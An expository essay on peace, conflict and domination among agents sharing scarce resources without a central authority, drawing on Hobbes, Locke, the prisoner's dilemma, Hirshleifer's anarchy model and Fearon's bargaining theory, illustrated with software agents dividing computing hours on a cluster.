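# Peace and conflict among autonomous agents that share finite resources without a central authority

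## The question and the concepts it needs

Can many independent agents share limited resources peacefully without a central authority, meaning a body that can enforce rules on all of them? Political philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and economists and computer scientists have joined them more recently. The agents may be people, states or computer programs. A small example with programs contains most of the difficulty. Ten software agents work for ten different owners, each with its own budget, and all of them run on one cluster of machines. The cluster has 100 hours of computing time available each day. Each agent could use 15 hours, so together they could use 150. No one supervises the cluster or can make all ten agents accept a division.

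This can end in four ways:

- Peace. The agents settle on some division, say ten hours each, and keep what they hold. Nobody seizes, destroys or attacks.
- Armed peace. No fighting takes place, but the agents spend resources on being able to fight. Each might pay to guard its own jobs and to keep ready a program that could crash a neighbour's.
- Conflict. Agents seize one another's hours, destroy or attack one another's work, or spend resources on doing so.
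- Domination. Stronger agents take what they want and weaker ones do not resist. The six strongest take 15 hours each, the seventh takes the ten that remain, and the last three get nothing.

Counting attacks cannot distinguish domination from peace, because a log of attacks would be empty under both. Stability does not separate them reliably either. An arrangement is stable if no agent or coalition gains by breaking it and it recovers from small shocks, and domination can come close to meeting both conditions. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a society in which everyone knows who is stronger than whom, a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has, and each agent can consume only a limited amount. If the strongest agent picks its favourite bundle, the second strongest picks from what is left, and so on down the ranking, nobody ends up wanting anything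 that it is able to take. The outcome is also efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that no reallocation would help one agent without hurting another. But in the basic model, agents lose nothing by using power, nobody invests in becoming stronger, and the weak cannot combine. If they could, the three agents with no computing time would have an obvious reason to combine against the seventh.

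Overuse is a different kind of failure, in which agents exhaust or overload a shared resource without attacking one another. It can ruin a society that is otherwise at peace, because it only requires each agent to take a little more than the resource can bear. Remedies for fighting, such as better defences, may not reduce it.

### Hobbes and Locke

The pessimistic expectation goes back to *Leviathan* (1651), by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Equal ability gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want something they cannot both have become enemies. Fear makes this worse, because someone who expects an attack does best to strike first. Even people who would be content with little have to expand, because they could not survive for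 long on defence alone. Hobbes's third cause of quarrel was glory, which makes people fight over slights. Promises do not help much, since people keep them only when they fear the consequences of breaking them. Hobbes concluded that people without a common power over them live in a state of war.

Hobbes counted a known readiness to fight as war, even without a battle. He compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Armed peace would therefore be war by his definition. But he conceded that kings stand permanently in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, and that their subjects can still work and prosper. This is a reason to distinguish armed peace from open conflict. Whether such a standoff holds depends partly on decisiveness, which is how strongly an advantage in fighting effort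 turns into an advantage in the share won.

John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), was more optimistic than Hobbes about life without a government. He argued that people are still bound by a law of nature, which they can discover by reason. It forbids them to harm one another's life, liberty or possessions, and everyone has the right to punish those who break it. He also thought property could exist without a ruler, because whoever gathers acorns or tills a field makes them his own by his labour, at least where "enough, and as good" remains for others. He therefore distinguished the state of nature from the state of war, which Hobbes had equated. People who live by reason without a common judge are in the state of nature, and a state of war begins only when someone uses force without right or openly plans to.

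This probably doesn't help the ten agents much, because Locke's account of peace depends on resources being plentiful.

Locke wrote that another man's drinking injures nobody who still has a whole river to drink from. On the cluster, every hour that one agent takes is an hour that another agent wanted, so Locke's condition that "enough, and as good" be left for others fails from the start. Locke recognized the problem of scarcity. In his account, Abraham and Lot agreed to part when their herds ran short of room, and communities turned to boundaries and laws once growing populations and money had made land scarce. He also granted that property in the state of nature is "very unsafe", because there is no settled law, no impartial judge and no power to carry out a sentence. Without a judge, a war tends to go on once it has begun. Locke therefore disagrees with Hobbes less than it first appears.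 He holds that peace without a ruler is possible, but that scarcity and a single serious dispute can each threaten it.

Later writers on spontaneous order tried to explain how restraint could arise without a ruler or a law of nature. The economist Robert Sugden states the thesis as "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it" (quoted in Crawford 2022). The order comes from conventions, patterns of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow them. For example, people on one stretch of the Yorkshire coast followed a rule about driftwood without formal enforcement. The first person to reach the shore after a storm could gather the wood into piles and mark each pile as his by putting two stones on top. If he left a pile there for two more high tides, he lost his claim to it.

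Game theorists study such rules with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two players want the same asset and each either stands firm or gives way. Both do better if the possessor stands firm and the intruder gives way than if they fight. In a laboratory experiment with people, *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) found the most coordination when players had earned their possession. So a convention can protect property, but how the holder got it also seems to matter.

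### Why restraint is hard, and when it pays

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why agents may fail to show restraint even when all of them would gain from it. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In this example, two of the ten agents, A and B, each have ten hours of computing time. A raider spends two hours of its own time and takes four of the other agent's. The table shows the hours each agent ends up with, A's first.

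| | B holds back | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A raids | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 hours by raiding and 10 by holding back. If B raids, A gets 8 hours by raiding and 6 by holding back. Raiding gets A two more hours either way, and the same is true for B. So both raid and get 8 hours each, when they could have had 10 by holding back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any game has this structure if the payoffs rank in the same order, from best to worst: defecting alone, cooperating together, defecting together, and cooperating alone.

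Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, read Hobbes's case for the state in much this way. Everyone prefers general restraint to general war, but no individual has a reason to hold back. A pact alone does not change that, because without coercion the parties have no more reason to keep it than they had to hold back before. The even split lies within the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to a fight, but the two agents still fail to reach it. In the book, Taylor attacks the conclusion that only a state can solve the problem.

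Overuse follows from similar arithmetic. A common-pool resource is a stock that several users can draw on, and whatever one takes is lost to the others. In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the example of a pasture on which every herdsman gains by adding another animal. Suppose that in the cluster, raids are impossible and the machines accept every request. All the work gets done as long as requests total no more than 100 hours. Beyond that, the machines lose time switching between tasks, and each extra hour requested cuts the output of every request by one percentage point.

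If all ten agents ask for ten hours, each gets ten hours of work done. If one agent asks for 11 instead, it gets 11 × 0.99 = 10.89, and the other nine drop to 9.9. The agent gains 0.89 hours, while the others together lose 0.9. But each of the others can also gain by asking for more, and this remains true until everyone asks for the full 15. The requests then total 150 hours, each requested hour yields half an hour of work, and each agent gets 7.5 hours of work done. The cluster has lost a quarter of its output without any agent attacking another.

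In this example, an agent gains more by taking advantage of the others when they are more restrained, so good behaviour may not spread. The eleventh hour is worth 0.89 to an agent when the others ask for ten, but only 0.44 when they ask for 15. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general difference between the commons and simpler models of public goods.

Whaling shows the same thing on a larger scale. Taylor recounts that in the 1950s and 1960s whalers brought the blue and fin-back whales close to extinction, knowing that they were killing more than the stocks could replace. Seventeen countries had set up a commission to regulate the catch, but it had no power to enforce anything. Members often agreed on quotas higher than biologists recommended, and did not always keep to the quotas they had agreed. By 1968 falling profits had driven all but two countries out of the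 industry.

The prospect of meeting again can make holding back the better choice. Suppose the two agents in the earlier example, which can raid each other, face another round with probability *p* after each round. Each holds back until the other raids, then raids in every later round. An agent that always holds back can expect 10/(1 − *p*) hours in total. An agent that raids at once gets 12 hours in the first round and eight in each later round, for an expected total of 12 + 8*p*/(1 − *p*). Holding back is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. For example, holding back yields 100 hours and raiding 84 when *p* is 0.9, but the totals are 12.5 and 14 when *p* is 0.2.

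In *Citation Classic Commentary*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1992) summarized his research as showing that cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge among egoists and prove stable, provided that "the shadow of the future is long enough". His best-known evidence came from two computer tournaments, both won by tit for tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

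The argument that repeated interaction can sustain peace is probably the most important one for peace without a ruler, but it is weaker than its fame suggests. If both agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to hold back in it, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. In experiments, people mostly do not reason this way until the last few rounds. Repetition also makes too many outcomes possible. Permanent mutual raiding is an equilibrium of the repeated game too, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone, and so are patterns with any amount of cooperation in between. The theory therefore shows only that peace can hold, not that agents will find it. There is also no single best way to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament closely modelled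 on Axelrod's.

The number of agents also matters. Two agents can easily see who raided whom. The economist Mancur Olson argued that larger groups are less likely to further their common interests, partly because nobody notices a single member's contribution and partly because organising is harder. Taylor regards the difficulty of organising as the most straightforward part of the argument. Olson himself considered the outcome indeterminate in groups small enough for members to react to one another, and ten agents on a cluster might well be such a group.

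### What "decentralised" means

A society is decentralised if it has no central authority. Its agents can still make agreements, follow customs and punish one another, and they can differ greatly in strength. Locke observed that the rulers of independent states are in a state of nature towards each other even if they have signed treaties, because only joining a single political body would end it.

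In most experiments with artificial agents that people describe as ungoverned, no agent has authority over the rest, but a designer has fixed the rules in advance: which actions exist, how fast a resource grows back, whether agents can steal, and what they lose if they do. The agents usually cannot break these rules. The designer can therefore decide the outcome without ever intervening. If the two-agent game had no raid, for example, both agents would keep their ten hours, whatever their character.

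Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argued that a valid society of AI agents does not yet exist and set four conditions for one. First, the agents need individual objectives that they can pursue even against one another or the system as a whole. A planner, a coder and a reviewer working on the same program do not meet this condition. Second, the agents need shared rules, including a way to settle disputes. Third, they need autonomy. Trading programs that rigidly execute their owners' strategies lack it, so the society in that case is one of firms. Fourth, there must be many agents in sustained interaction, so that patterns appear that nobody could infer from the individual agents.

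Each existing system falls short in some way. One simulation had 10,000 agents, but they shared cooperative goals under governance fixed by the designer. Experiments with competing sellers involve real conflicts of interest, but often only two agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has the scale, but its public record does not show how much the agents decide for themselves and how much they follow their users' instructions. The closest thing to Sugden's spontaneous order is an experiment in which language-model agents settled on shared conventions without direction, but the agents were otherwise alike and had only two conventions to choose from.

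The condition about rules fits poorly with the question of whether agents can keep the peace without a ruler. Lee and colleagues say that independent agents on the open internet do not form a society, because they have no common norms and no means of resolving disputes. The ten agents on the cluster would fail to qualify for the same reason. The rules Lee and colleagues have in mind come mainly from the platform that hosts the agents, but a platform that settles disputes and penalises violations is a central authority. A population could therefore meet all four conditions without showing whether its members would keep the peace on their own.

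## Hirshleifer's model of anarchy: when armed coexistence holds

The economist Jack Hirshleifer built his model of anarchy around how much each agent chooses to put into fighting. Most real agents have this choice, but in the prisoner's dilemma an agent can only raid or hold back. Earlier economists had mostly relied on the dilemma. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) describes weekly workshops in 1972 at which Winston Bush, Gordon Tullock, James Buchanan and others tried to work out what a society without government would look like. Most of them treated it as a prisoner's dilemma and expected predation to prevail. Bush's example was the first meeting of Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who know little of each other, may never meet again and have nobody to enforce a promise.

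*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Hirshleifer's examples include Chicago's gangs under Prohibition, gold miners and claim jumpers in California, territorial animals, and states competing for the world's resources. He wrote that "anarchy is not chaos" because it can settle into a lasting pattern in which everyone produces, everyone arms and nobody takes everything. He argued that this pattern lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and each agent's income exceeds its viability minimum, the lowest income on which it can survive.

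### From fighting effort to shares

Each agent in the model holds part of a fixed resource and divides it between production and fighting. Only production yields income, but fighting determines how much of the resource the agent will hold. Fighting effort includes both attack and defence. The agents cannot negotiate a settlement or form coalitions.

To get from effort to shares, the model needs what economists call a contest success function, a rule that turns each side's fighting effort into its share of the prize or its chance of winning it. Hirshleifer used the ratio form. If two agents put in efforts F₁ and F₂, their shares p₁ and p₂ satisfy

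p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m

where m is decisiveness. Suppose one agent puts in twice as much effort as the other. It gets 59 per cent of the resource if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 80 per cent if m is 2.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, call this the workhorse function of the field and give m a second meaning. One can derive the formula by supposing that each side's performance in battle is its effort multiplied by a random factor. A higher m then means that luck matters less. They also point out that a contest need not involve fighting, since arms can serve as a deterrent or a bargaining tool. The same equations therefore describe both armed peace, in which agents only keep their forces ready, and open conflict, in which they use them. The model treats both as using the same resources and leaves out the destruction that open war usually causes.

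### Why coexistence breaks down when m reaches 1

The agents fight using the resources they hold, so an agent that gains resources can fight more in the next round. Whether this feedback fades or keeps growing depends on m.

In one example, agents A and B each start with 50 hours of computing time, and m is 0.5. A always puts 40 per cent of its holdings into fighting, and B always puts in 20 per cent. In the first round A's effort is twice B's, so A's share is √2 times B's and A ends up with 58.6 hours. In the second round A has more hours than B and still commits a larger fraction of them to fighting, so it gets 62.7 hours, and in the third it gets 64.7. Each gain is smaller than the last, and the division settles at 66.7 hours for A and 33.3 for B.

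The general result takes two lines. Write f for the fraction of its holdings that an agent spends on fighting. Its effort F is then f times what it holds, and what it holds is proportional to its share p. Once the division has settled, the shares on both sides of the equation are the same:

p₁/p₂ = (f₁/f₂)^m × (p₁/p₂)^m

Collecting the shares on the left gives

p₁/p₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1−m))

When m is 0.5, the exponent m/(1−m) is 1, which is why A, with twice B's fraction, got twice B's share. The exponent is 4 when m is 0.8 and 9 when m is 0.9. If A's fraction is a tenth higher than B's, A's settled share is 52 per cent when m is 0.5, 59 per cent when m is 0.8 and 70 per cent when m is 0.9.

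At m = 1 the exponent has no finite value and the division never settles. A's lead over B doubles every round, from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1, and after ten rounds B has less than a tenth of an hour. When m is above 1, an agent can take over without being more warlike. If both spend the same fraction on fighting, m is 1.5 and A starts with a tenth more than B, then after ten rounds A holds more than 240 times as much as B. With m at 0.5, the same head start shrinks to about 5 per cent after one round and 2 per cent after two. The arrangement therefore recovers from small shocks when m is below 1 but magnifies them when m is above 1.

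### How much the agents spend on fighting

So far the fractions have been arbitrary. In the model each agent picks the fraction that gives it the highest settled income, taking the others' fractions as given. Suppose that N identical agents share a resource R, that one unit of the resource buys one unit of fighting effort, and that one unit put into production yields one unit of income. Agent i's income is then

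y = (1 − f) × p × R

Raising f slightly has two effects. Production falls, which lowers income at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − f). The agent's share rises, which raises income at a proportional rate of (m/(1−m)) × (1 − p)/f. The factor 1 − p is there because an agent can only gain what others hold. At the best choice the two rates are equal, and since the agents are identical, each has a share of 1/N. Substituting this and solving for f gives

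f = m(N − 1)/(N − m)

and each agent's income comes to R(1 − m)/(N − m).

With a resource of 100 and m at 0.5, the results are:

| Number of agents | Spent on fighting | Income of each | Income of each in full peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 44% | 11.1 | 20 |
| 8 | 47% | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 47% | 5.3 | 10 |

The last row applies to the ten agents on the cluster if each can take hours from any of the others. Each gets 5.3 hours of useful work out of a possible ten, even though each is making its best choice given what the others do. If one agent cut its fighting to 40 per cent of its hours while the others carried on, its share would fall from 10 hours to 8.6 and its income from 5.3 to about 5.1. If all ten cut back to 40 per cent together, each would have 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that each agent chooses how much to fight instead of choosing between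 two options.

Agents in larger groups fight more, because an agent that holds a tenth of the resource has nine tenths left to win, while one of two equal agents has only half. The effect levels off, since f approaches m as the number of agents grows. When m is 0.5, agents never spend more than half the resource on fighting, however many there are. In a large group with m close to 1, they spend nearly everything on fighting, so income approaches zero near the same value of m at which the division stops being stable.

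The formula for f does not include the size of the resource. If the cluster doubles to 200 hours, the ten agents still spend 47 per cent on fighting, although each now keeps 10.5 hours. Locke's peace depended on plenty, but in this model plenty would make everyone richer without reducing the fraction spent on fighting.

### The viability minimum

Now suppose that an agent needs an income of 6 to keep running. In full peace, ten agents would earn 10 each, and the cluster could support as many as 16. Under anarchy with m at 0.5, the ten earn 5.3 each, so they all fall below the minimum together. The arrangement cannot last, even though decisiveness is well below 1 and no agent has attacked more than before.

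The outcome depends on which agents fail first, which the equations do not determine. If two of the ten fail, the remaining eight earn 6.7 each and anarchy can resume with fewer members. But eight is the most that this cluster can support, and if the resource then shrinks from 100 to 89, they earn 5.9 each, which is below the minimum. All ten could have survived if m had been about 0.42 or lower, so a modest reduction in decisiveness would have the same effect as removing two agents.

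In the model, agents do not change their behaviour as they fall below the minimum. That seems doubtful, because an agent about to fail has little to lose and might gamble on an all-out attack, or it might accept terms it would otherwise have refused.

### How anarchy ends

Hirshleifer thought that anarchy could break down in two ways. One is into "amorphy", meaning absence of form, in which nobody holds or defends anything and everyone consumes resources on the move. Fish do this in the open sea, where food is too fleeting for a territory to be worth defending. Biologists call this scramble competition, and Hirshleifer complained that the everyday use of "anarchy" fails to distinguish it from competition in which agents hold and defend resources. Amorphy need not be violent, but its typical danger is overuse, because an agent that leaves something for later has no claim to it.

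Anarchy can also give way to a more organised system such as hierarchy. This is easy to imagine when the decisiveness parameter m is above 1, because small leads then grow until one agent holds nearly everything. Several of the earlier writers expected hierarchy to arise in other ways. Powell and Stringham report that Tullock thought those with an advantage in using force would overpower the weak and impose a government. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined firms competing to sell protection, one of which would become dominant and turn into a minimal state.

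The weak might even prefer such a ruler. A ruler who stopped all fighting on the cluster and kept 40 of the 100 hours would leave each of the ten agents with 6, which is more than they earn under anarchy. Tullock similarly argued that a ruler could benefit everyone by ending other people's use of force and making production worthwhile. The ruler might keep more than 40, however, and hierarchy does not necessarily end the fighting. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, it tends to reduce conflict among a ruler's subjects and replace it with better-organised conflict between rulers.

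A society can also run out of producers. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 players on a grid, using the same contest function as Hirshleifer. Cooperators created wealth, defectors exploited them, and fighters forced their neighbours into contests in which the winner took what the loser had staked. Every player lost a tenth of its wealth each round and tended to copy neighbours who were doing better. When players staked little and defection earned only slightly more than cooperation, everyone ended up cooperating. Above a critical stake, fighters and cooperators coexisted, and cooperation survived temptations to defect that would otherwise have destroyed it. But when the temptation was high enough, the cooperators disappeared, and nobody was left to replace the wealth lost each round.

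These players imitated one another and did not calculate anything, so armed coexistence doesn't seem to require agents that can solve Hirshleifer's equations. But all players staked the same fixed fraction of their wealth, so the simulation left out the arms race that makes anarchy wasteful in Hirshleifer's model.

### What raises or lowers decisiveness

If m measures how little luck counts, anything that makes fights less predictable lowers it. Targets that can be taken piece by piece probably lower it too. On the cluster, m would be low if each raid captured a few hours and the victim could carry on with the rest, and high if the stronger attacker could obtain a password to everything its victim owned.

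Defence also helps, but in a different way. Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent a defender's advantage by a separate number, φ, the defender's chance of winning when both sides are equally armed. This advantage matters most when m is low and fighting is indecisive. If φ is 0.75, an attacker needs nine times the defender's effort to make the odds even when m is 0.5, three times when m is 1, and about 1.7 times when m is 2.

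*Jack Hirshleifer*, a page of tributes from his old department, UCLA Economics, quotes a summary of the conditions for peace from his work on conflict. They include low decisiveness, technology that favours defence, and small stakes. Greater productive complementarity, meaning that each side's work is worth more when the other side works too, is not on the list. Hirshleifer found that it did not systematically favour peace, although one would expect agents that depend on each other's output to fight less.

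The remark about stakes looks odd beside the formula for f, in which the size of the resource plays no part. The explanation is probably that the ratio form is only one of several contest functions. In another common one, the logistic form, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts:

p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

Here k measures how much each extra unit of effort counts, and the size of the prize does matter. Full peace is impossible in the ratio form, because if neither side is armed, whoever gets the first weapon takes everything. It can be possible in the logistic form, where the first weapon only slightly improves its owner's chance of winning.

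### When the agents are unequal

Hirshleifer argued in 1991 that under anarchy, poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, even though the rich can afford more weapons. He called this the paradox of power. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) explain in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders have a rational motive to invest relatively more in fighting.

The argument uses a different model from the one above. Each side has a fixed endowment that nobody can seize, and the two fight over what they produce with it. Suppose one agent has 70 hours and the other has 30. Their output goes into a common pool, which is divided according to their fighting efforts by the ratio form with m at 0.5. Each hour that either agent moves from production to fighting shrinks the pool by one hour, so both face the same trade-off and choose the same amount of fighting, 16.7 hours.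 That is 24 per cent of the rich agent's endowment and 56 per cent of the poor agent's. They split the resulting pool of 66.7 hours evenly, so the poor agent rises from 30 hours to 33.3 while the rich one falls from 70 to 33.3.

The paradox disappears if decisiveness is high enough. When m is 4, the poor agent spends all 30 of its hours on fighting and would spend more if it had them. The rich agent spends about 38 hours on fighting and takes 71 per cent of the pool, slightly more than its 70 per cent of the endowments. But the pool is now so small that this share amounts to only 23 hours. In this version, decisiveness above 1 does not destroy the arrangement, because losing a round does not reduce what an agent can spend on the next one.

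Conflict can thus reduce inequality, as Durham and colleagues suggest when they use the paradox to explain political redistribution from rich to poor. In the first example, however, it closed a gap of 40 hours by destroying a third of everything, and it made the poor agent only 3.3 hours better off. The effect also may not last. *Continuing Conflict*, a study of two rival groups that fight continuously over renewable natural resources, found that the paradox corrects itself over time. It also found that when production damages the disputed resource, a small amount of conflict makes the groups better off, presumably because it draws effort away from exploiting the resource.

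### The laboratory test

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects to test whether people behave this way. In each of sixteen rounds, subjects divided an endowment between production and fighting, as in the 1991 model. Some kept the same partner throughout, and others met a randomly chosen partner each round. The experimenters asked whether choices would come closer to the Nash solution, in which each side does the best it can given what the other does, or to the cooperative solution, in which both sides fight less and earn more in total.

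The results overwhelmingly supported the Nash solution and also supported the paradox of power, but subjects typically drifted somewhat towards cooperation. The drift was stronger among those with fixed partners, and stronger in the sixteenth round than over the whole session. Partners also tended to depart from the Nash solution in the same direction. Durham and colleagues took these patterns as a sign that people were learning to cooperate, but stressed that noncooperative play dominated.

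The experiment is a useful test of Axelrod's argument that cooperation can last when players expect to meet many more times. Fixed partners had that expectation, and they fought less but came nowhere near stopping. One reason may be that restraint is harder to recognize in a contest than in a prisoner's dilemma. A player that sees its partner spend a little less on fighting cannot easily tell an offer of peace from a change of tactics. Sixteen rounds may also have been too few.

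### Peace at a single meeting, and the power of the unproductive

Peace may not require repeated interaction. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, Skaperdas (1992) studied agents that choose between productive and coercive activities and concluded that conflict is not inevitable even when they meet only once.

An example using the logistic form shows how. Suppose two agents have 50 hours each, everything they produce goes into a common pool, and k is 0.01. If neither arms, the pool is 100 and each gets 50. An agent that puts one hour into weapons raises its share from 50 to 50.25 per cent, but the pool falls to 99, so it ends up with 49.7 hours. Arming leaves it worse off, even though there is no future to consider and nobody to punish a raid. This is peace in the full sense, and it depends entirely on weapons being ineffective.

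Skaperdas also found that cooperation is compatible with one agent dominating the other, and that, other things equal, an agent has less power the more its resources are worth in production, because it gives up more output with each hour it spends on arms. Suppose that one agent produces 1.5 units an hour and the other 0.5, that they again have 50 hours each, and that k is 0.02. At this value of k, two equally productive agents would both stay unarmed. Here the less productive agent spends about 40 of its hours on weapons, and the other does best to spend none. The more productive agent makes 75 of the roughly 80 units in the pool but keeps about 25, while the less productive agent takes about 55.

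This outcome is plainly domination, even though neither agent can do better by changing course alone. In both models, what matters is how much an agent must give up to fight. The agent that gives up least may be the weaker one, as in the paradox of power, but it need not be weak or deserving. If agents differ in how much they can produce, a low level of fighting may mean that the most productive ones have found it better to hand over resources than to fight.

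### Groups whose members free-ride

Hirshleifer models each contestant as a single actor, but gangs, tribes and states have many members, each of whom may prefer to let the others fight. Olson saw this free-riding as a weakness of large groups, but it can also promote peace.

Suppose two groups of five share the resource of 100, with m at 0.5, and each group divides its holdings equally among its members. If each group acts as one, it spends a third of its holdings on fighting, and every member keeps 6.7. If each member decides alone, it supplies all the resources for its own fighting but four fifths of what it wins goes to the other members, so it spends only 9 per cent on fighting and keeps 9.1.

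*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) reached the opposite conclusion from Hirshleifer's. When the model includes this collective action problem inside groups, production and fighting can coexist stably even if decisiveness between groups is above 1 and each agent needs a high income.

The simple form of free-riding described above would not be enough to produce that result. It lowers the level of fighting, but a group that gets ahead can still turn its extra resources into extra effort, and at m above 1 its lead would still grow. Part of the difference may lie in where resources come from. In Hausken's earlier model, from *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, each new agent enlarges the total that the agents divide. Hirshleifer's agents instead fight over a fixed resource and use what they won in one round to fight the next. The threshold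 at m = 1 depends on this reuse of winnings, so it is best read as a warning about cases in which agents fight using the same resource they are fighting over.

Even in Hausken's model, the balance gets gradually easier to upset as decisiveness rises. It is also easier to upset when fighting is costly, when groups differ in fighting ability, and when they are equal in size. Higher decisiveness reduces the number of groups that can coexist. Costlier fighting, for example with expensive weapons, allows more groups to coexist even though it makes the balance among them less stable.

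## Two unequal agents: when bargaining prevents a fight

Hirshleifer's agents cannot negotiate, so they keep using resources to fight even though all of them would gain by cutting back. It is harder to explain why two agents who can negotiate would fight. Fighting uses up resources, so both would do better to agree on the division they expect a fight to produce and keep the resources they would have lost. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), called this the central puzzle about war. He argued that the lack of a central authority, a common explanation for war, explains why nothing stops two sides from using force but not why they fail to find a bargain that both prefer. He thought that rational agents could fail for three reasons: private information, commitment problems and, less plausibly, goods they cannot divide.

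### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B dispute 100 hours of computing time, of which A holds 70 and B holds 30. If they fight, each has a half chance of winning all 100 hours, and each uses up ten hours fighting whether it wins or loses. Each can therefore expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 hours from a fight, and neither will accept less than that in a bargain. The bargaining range gives A between 40 and 60 hours and B the rest. Its width of 20 hours equals the total the two agents would use up by fighting.

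The present division lies outside this range. B has 30 hours and expects 40 from fighting, so A would have to transfer at least 10 hours to B to keep the peace. A would give up to 30 hours to avoid a fight.

More generally, if A would win a fight with probability p, the fight would leave A with an expected share of p, minus its losses from fighting. If those losses are c₁ for A and c₂ for B, measured as fractions of the disputed good's value, both sides prefer a division to a fight when A's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Such a division always exists if fighting causes any loss, and the range is wider if the agents dislike risk. Fearon's proof assumes that there is one true probability of winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the good as finely as they wish. He considered these assumptions mild.

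The assumption about gambling may fail for an agent close to its viability minimum. If B needs 65 hours to keep running, a share of 50 is worth nothing to it, while a fight gives it an even chance of survival. A would rather fight than keep 35 hours, so no bargain is acceptable to both.

### Wealth that does not match power

The range depends on each side's chance of winning and on how much fighting uses up, but not on the current division. Whether that division is safe depends on how closely it matches each side's chance of winning. Throughout the table, a fight uses up ten hours for each side.

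| Hours held by A and B | A's chance of winning | Hours for A that both prefer to a fight | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 0.5 | 40 to 60 | At least 10 from A to B |
| 70 and 30 | 0.7 | 60 to 80 | None |
| 90 and 10 | 0.9 | 80 to 100 | None |
| 50 and 50 | 0.8 | 70 to 90 | At least 20 from B to A |

The equal division in the table needs the largest transfer, while the most unequal one needs none. Robert Powell reached this conclusion in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), using a model in which two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory, and either can attack instead of answering a proposal. He calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting than it has now. At most one state can be dissatisfied, because fighting causes losses and the two states' expected gains from it therefore add up to less than the whole territory. If each side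 knows how large the other's losses would be, the satisfied state offers just enough to prevent an attack, and war never happens, however unequal the two are in power. In the first row of the table, A would hand over exactly ten hours.

In Powell's model, the risk of war is lowest when the distribution of power matches the distribution of benefits, so neither equal nor unequal power is better for peace in general. Political scientists had long disagreed about which was better, and studies of past wars supported both views. Powell suggested that the studies may have disagreed partly because they measured power without accounting for how benefits were already divided.

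This kind of peace can be unfair. In the last row, B gives up 20 of its 50 hours only because A is stronger, which is hard to distinguish from domination.

Inequality can also create the mismatch. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) found in *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* that when two agents each divide a resource between weapons and production, the poorer agent strictly prefers war and the richer one prefers peace if the gap in wealth is large enough. Suppose that the agents have 80 and 20 hours, that the loser of a fight forfeits everything, that a fight destroys nothing and that decisiveness is 1. The poorer agent puts all 20 hours into weapons, and the richer one does best to put in about 25. The poorer agent then wins 45 per cent of the time and expects nearly 25 hours, which is more than the 20 it has in peace. If the agents start with 70 and 30 hours, each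 expects 25 from a fight, so the poorer one prefers peace. Inequality therefore matters more when a poor agent can fight almost as hard as a rich one than when strength grows in step with wealth.

### Private information

If both sides know everything, a mismatch leads only to a transfer. It becomes dangerous when one side does not know how much it has to concede. Suppose A knows that the odds are even but not whether a fight would cost B five hours or 15. B expects 45 hours from fighting if its cost is low and 35 if it is high. If A offers 45, B will accept in either case, and A keeps 55. If A offers 35, B will accept only if its cost is high, which leaves A with 65. If B's cost is low, it will fight, and A can expect only 40.

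If A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B would lose little by fighting, the smaller offer is worth an average of 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 40 = 58.75 hours to A, more than the 55 hours from the larger offer. A therefore makes the smaller offer and accepts a one-in-four risk of an avoidable fight.

B cannot prevent this by telling A that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high. Fearon argued that ignorance can cause war only because each side has an incentive to misrepresent, since otherwise the two sides could ask each other. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

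Agents can also disagree about their odds of winning. If each side were certain of winning the 100 hours, each would demand at least 90, and no division could satisfy both. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces.

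A signal is more convincing if a weaker agent would not want to send it. Mobilising troops is one example. But the most convincing signals often create a real risk of war, so an agent may make a fight more likely to show that it is willing to have one.

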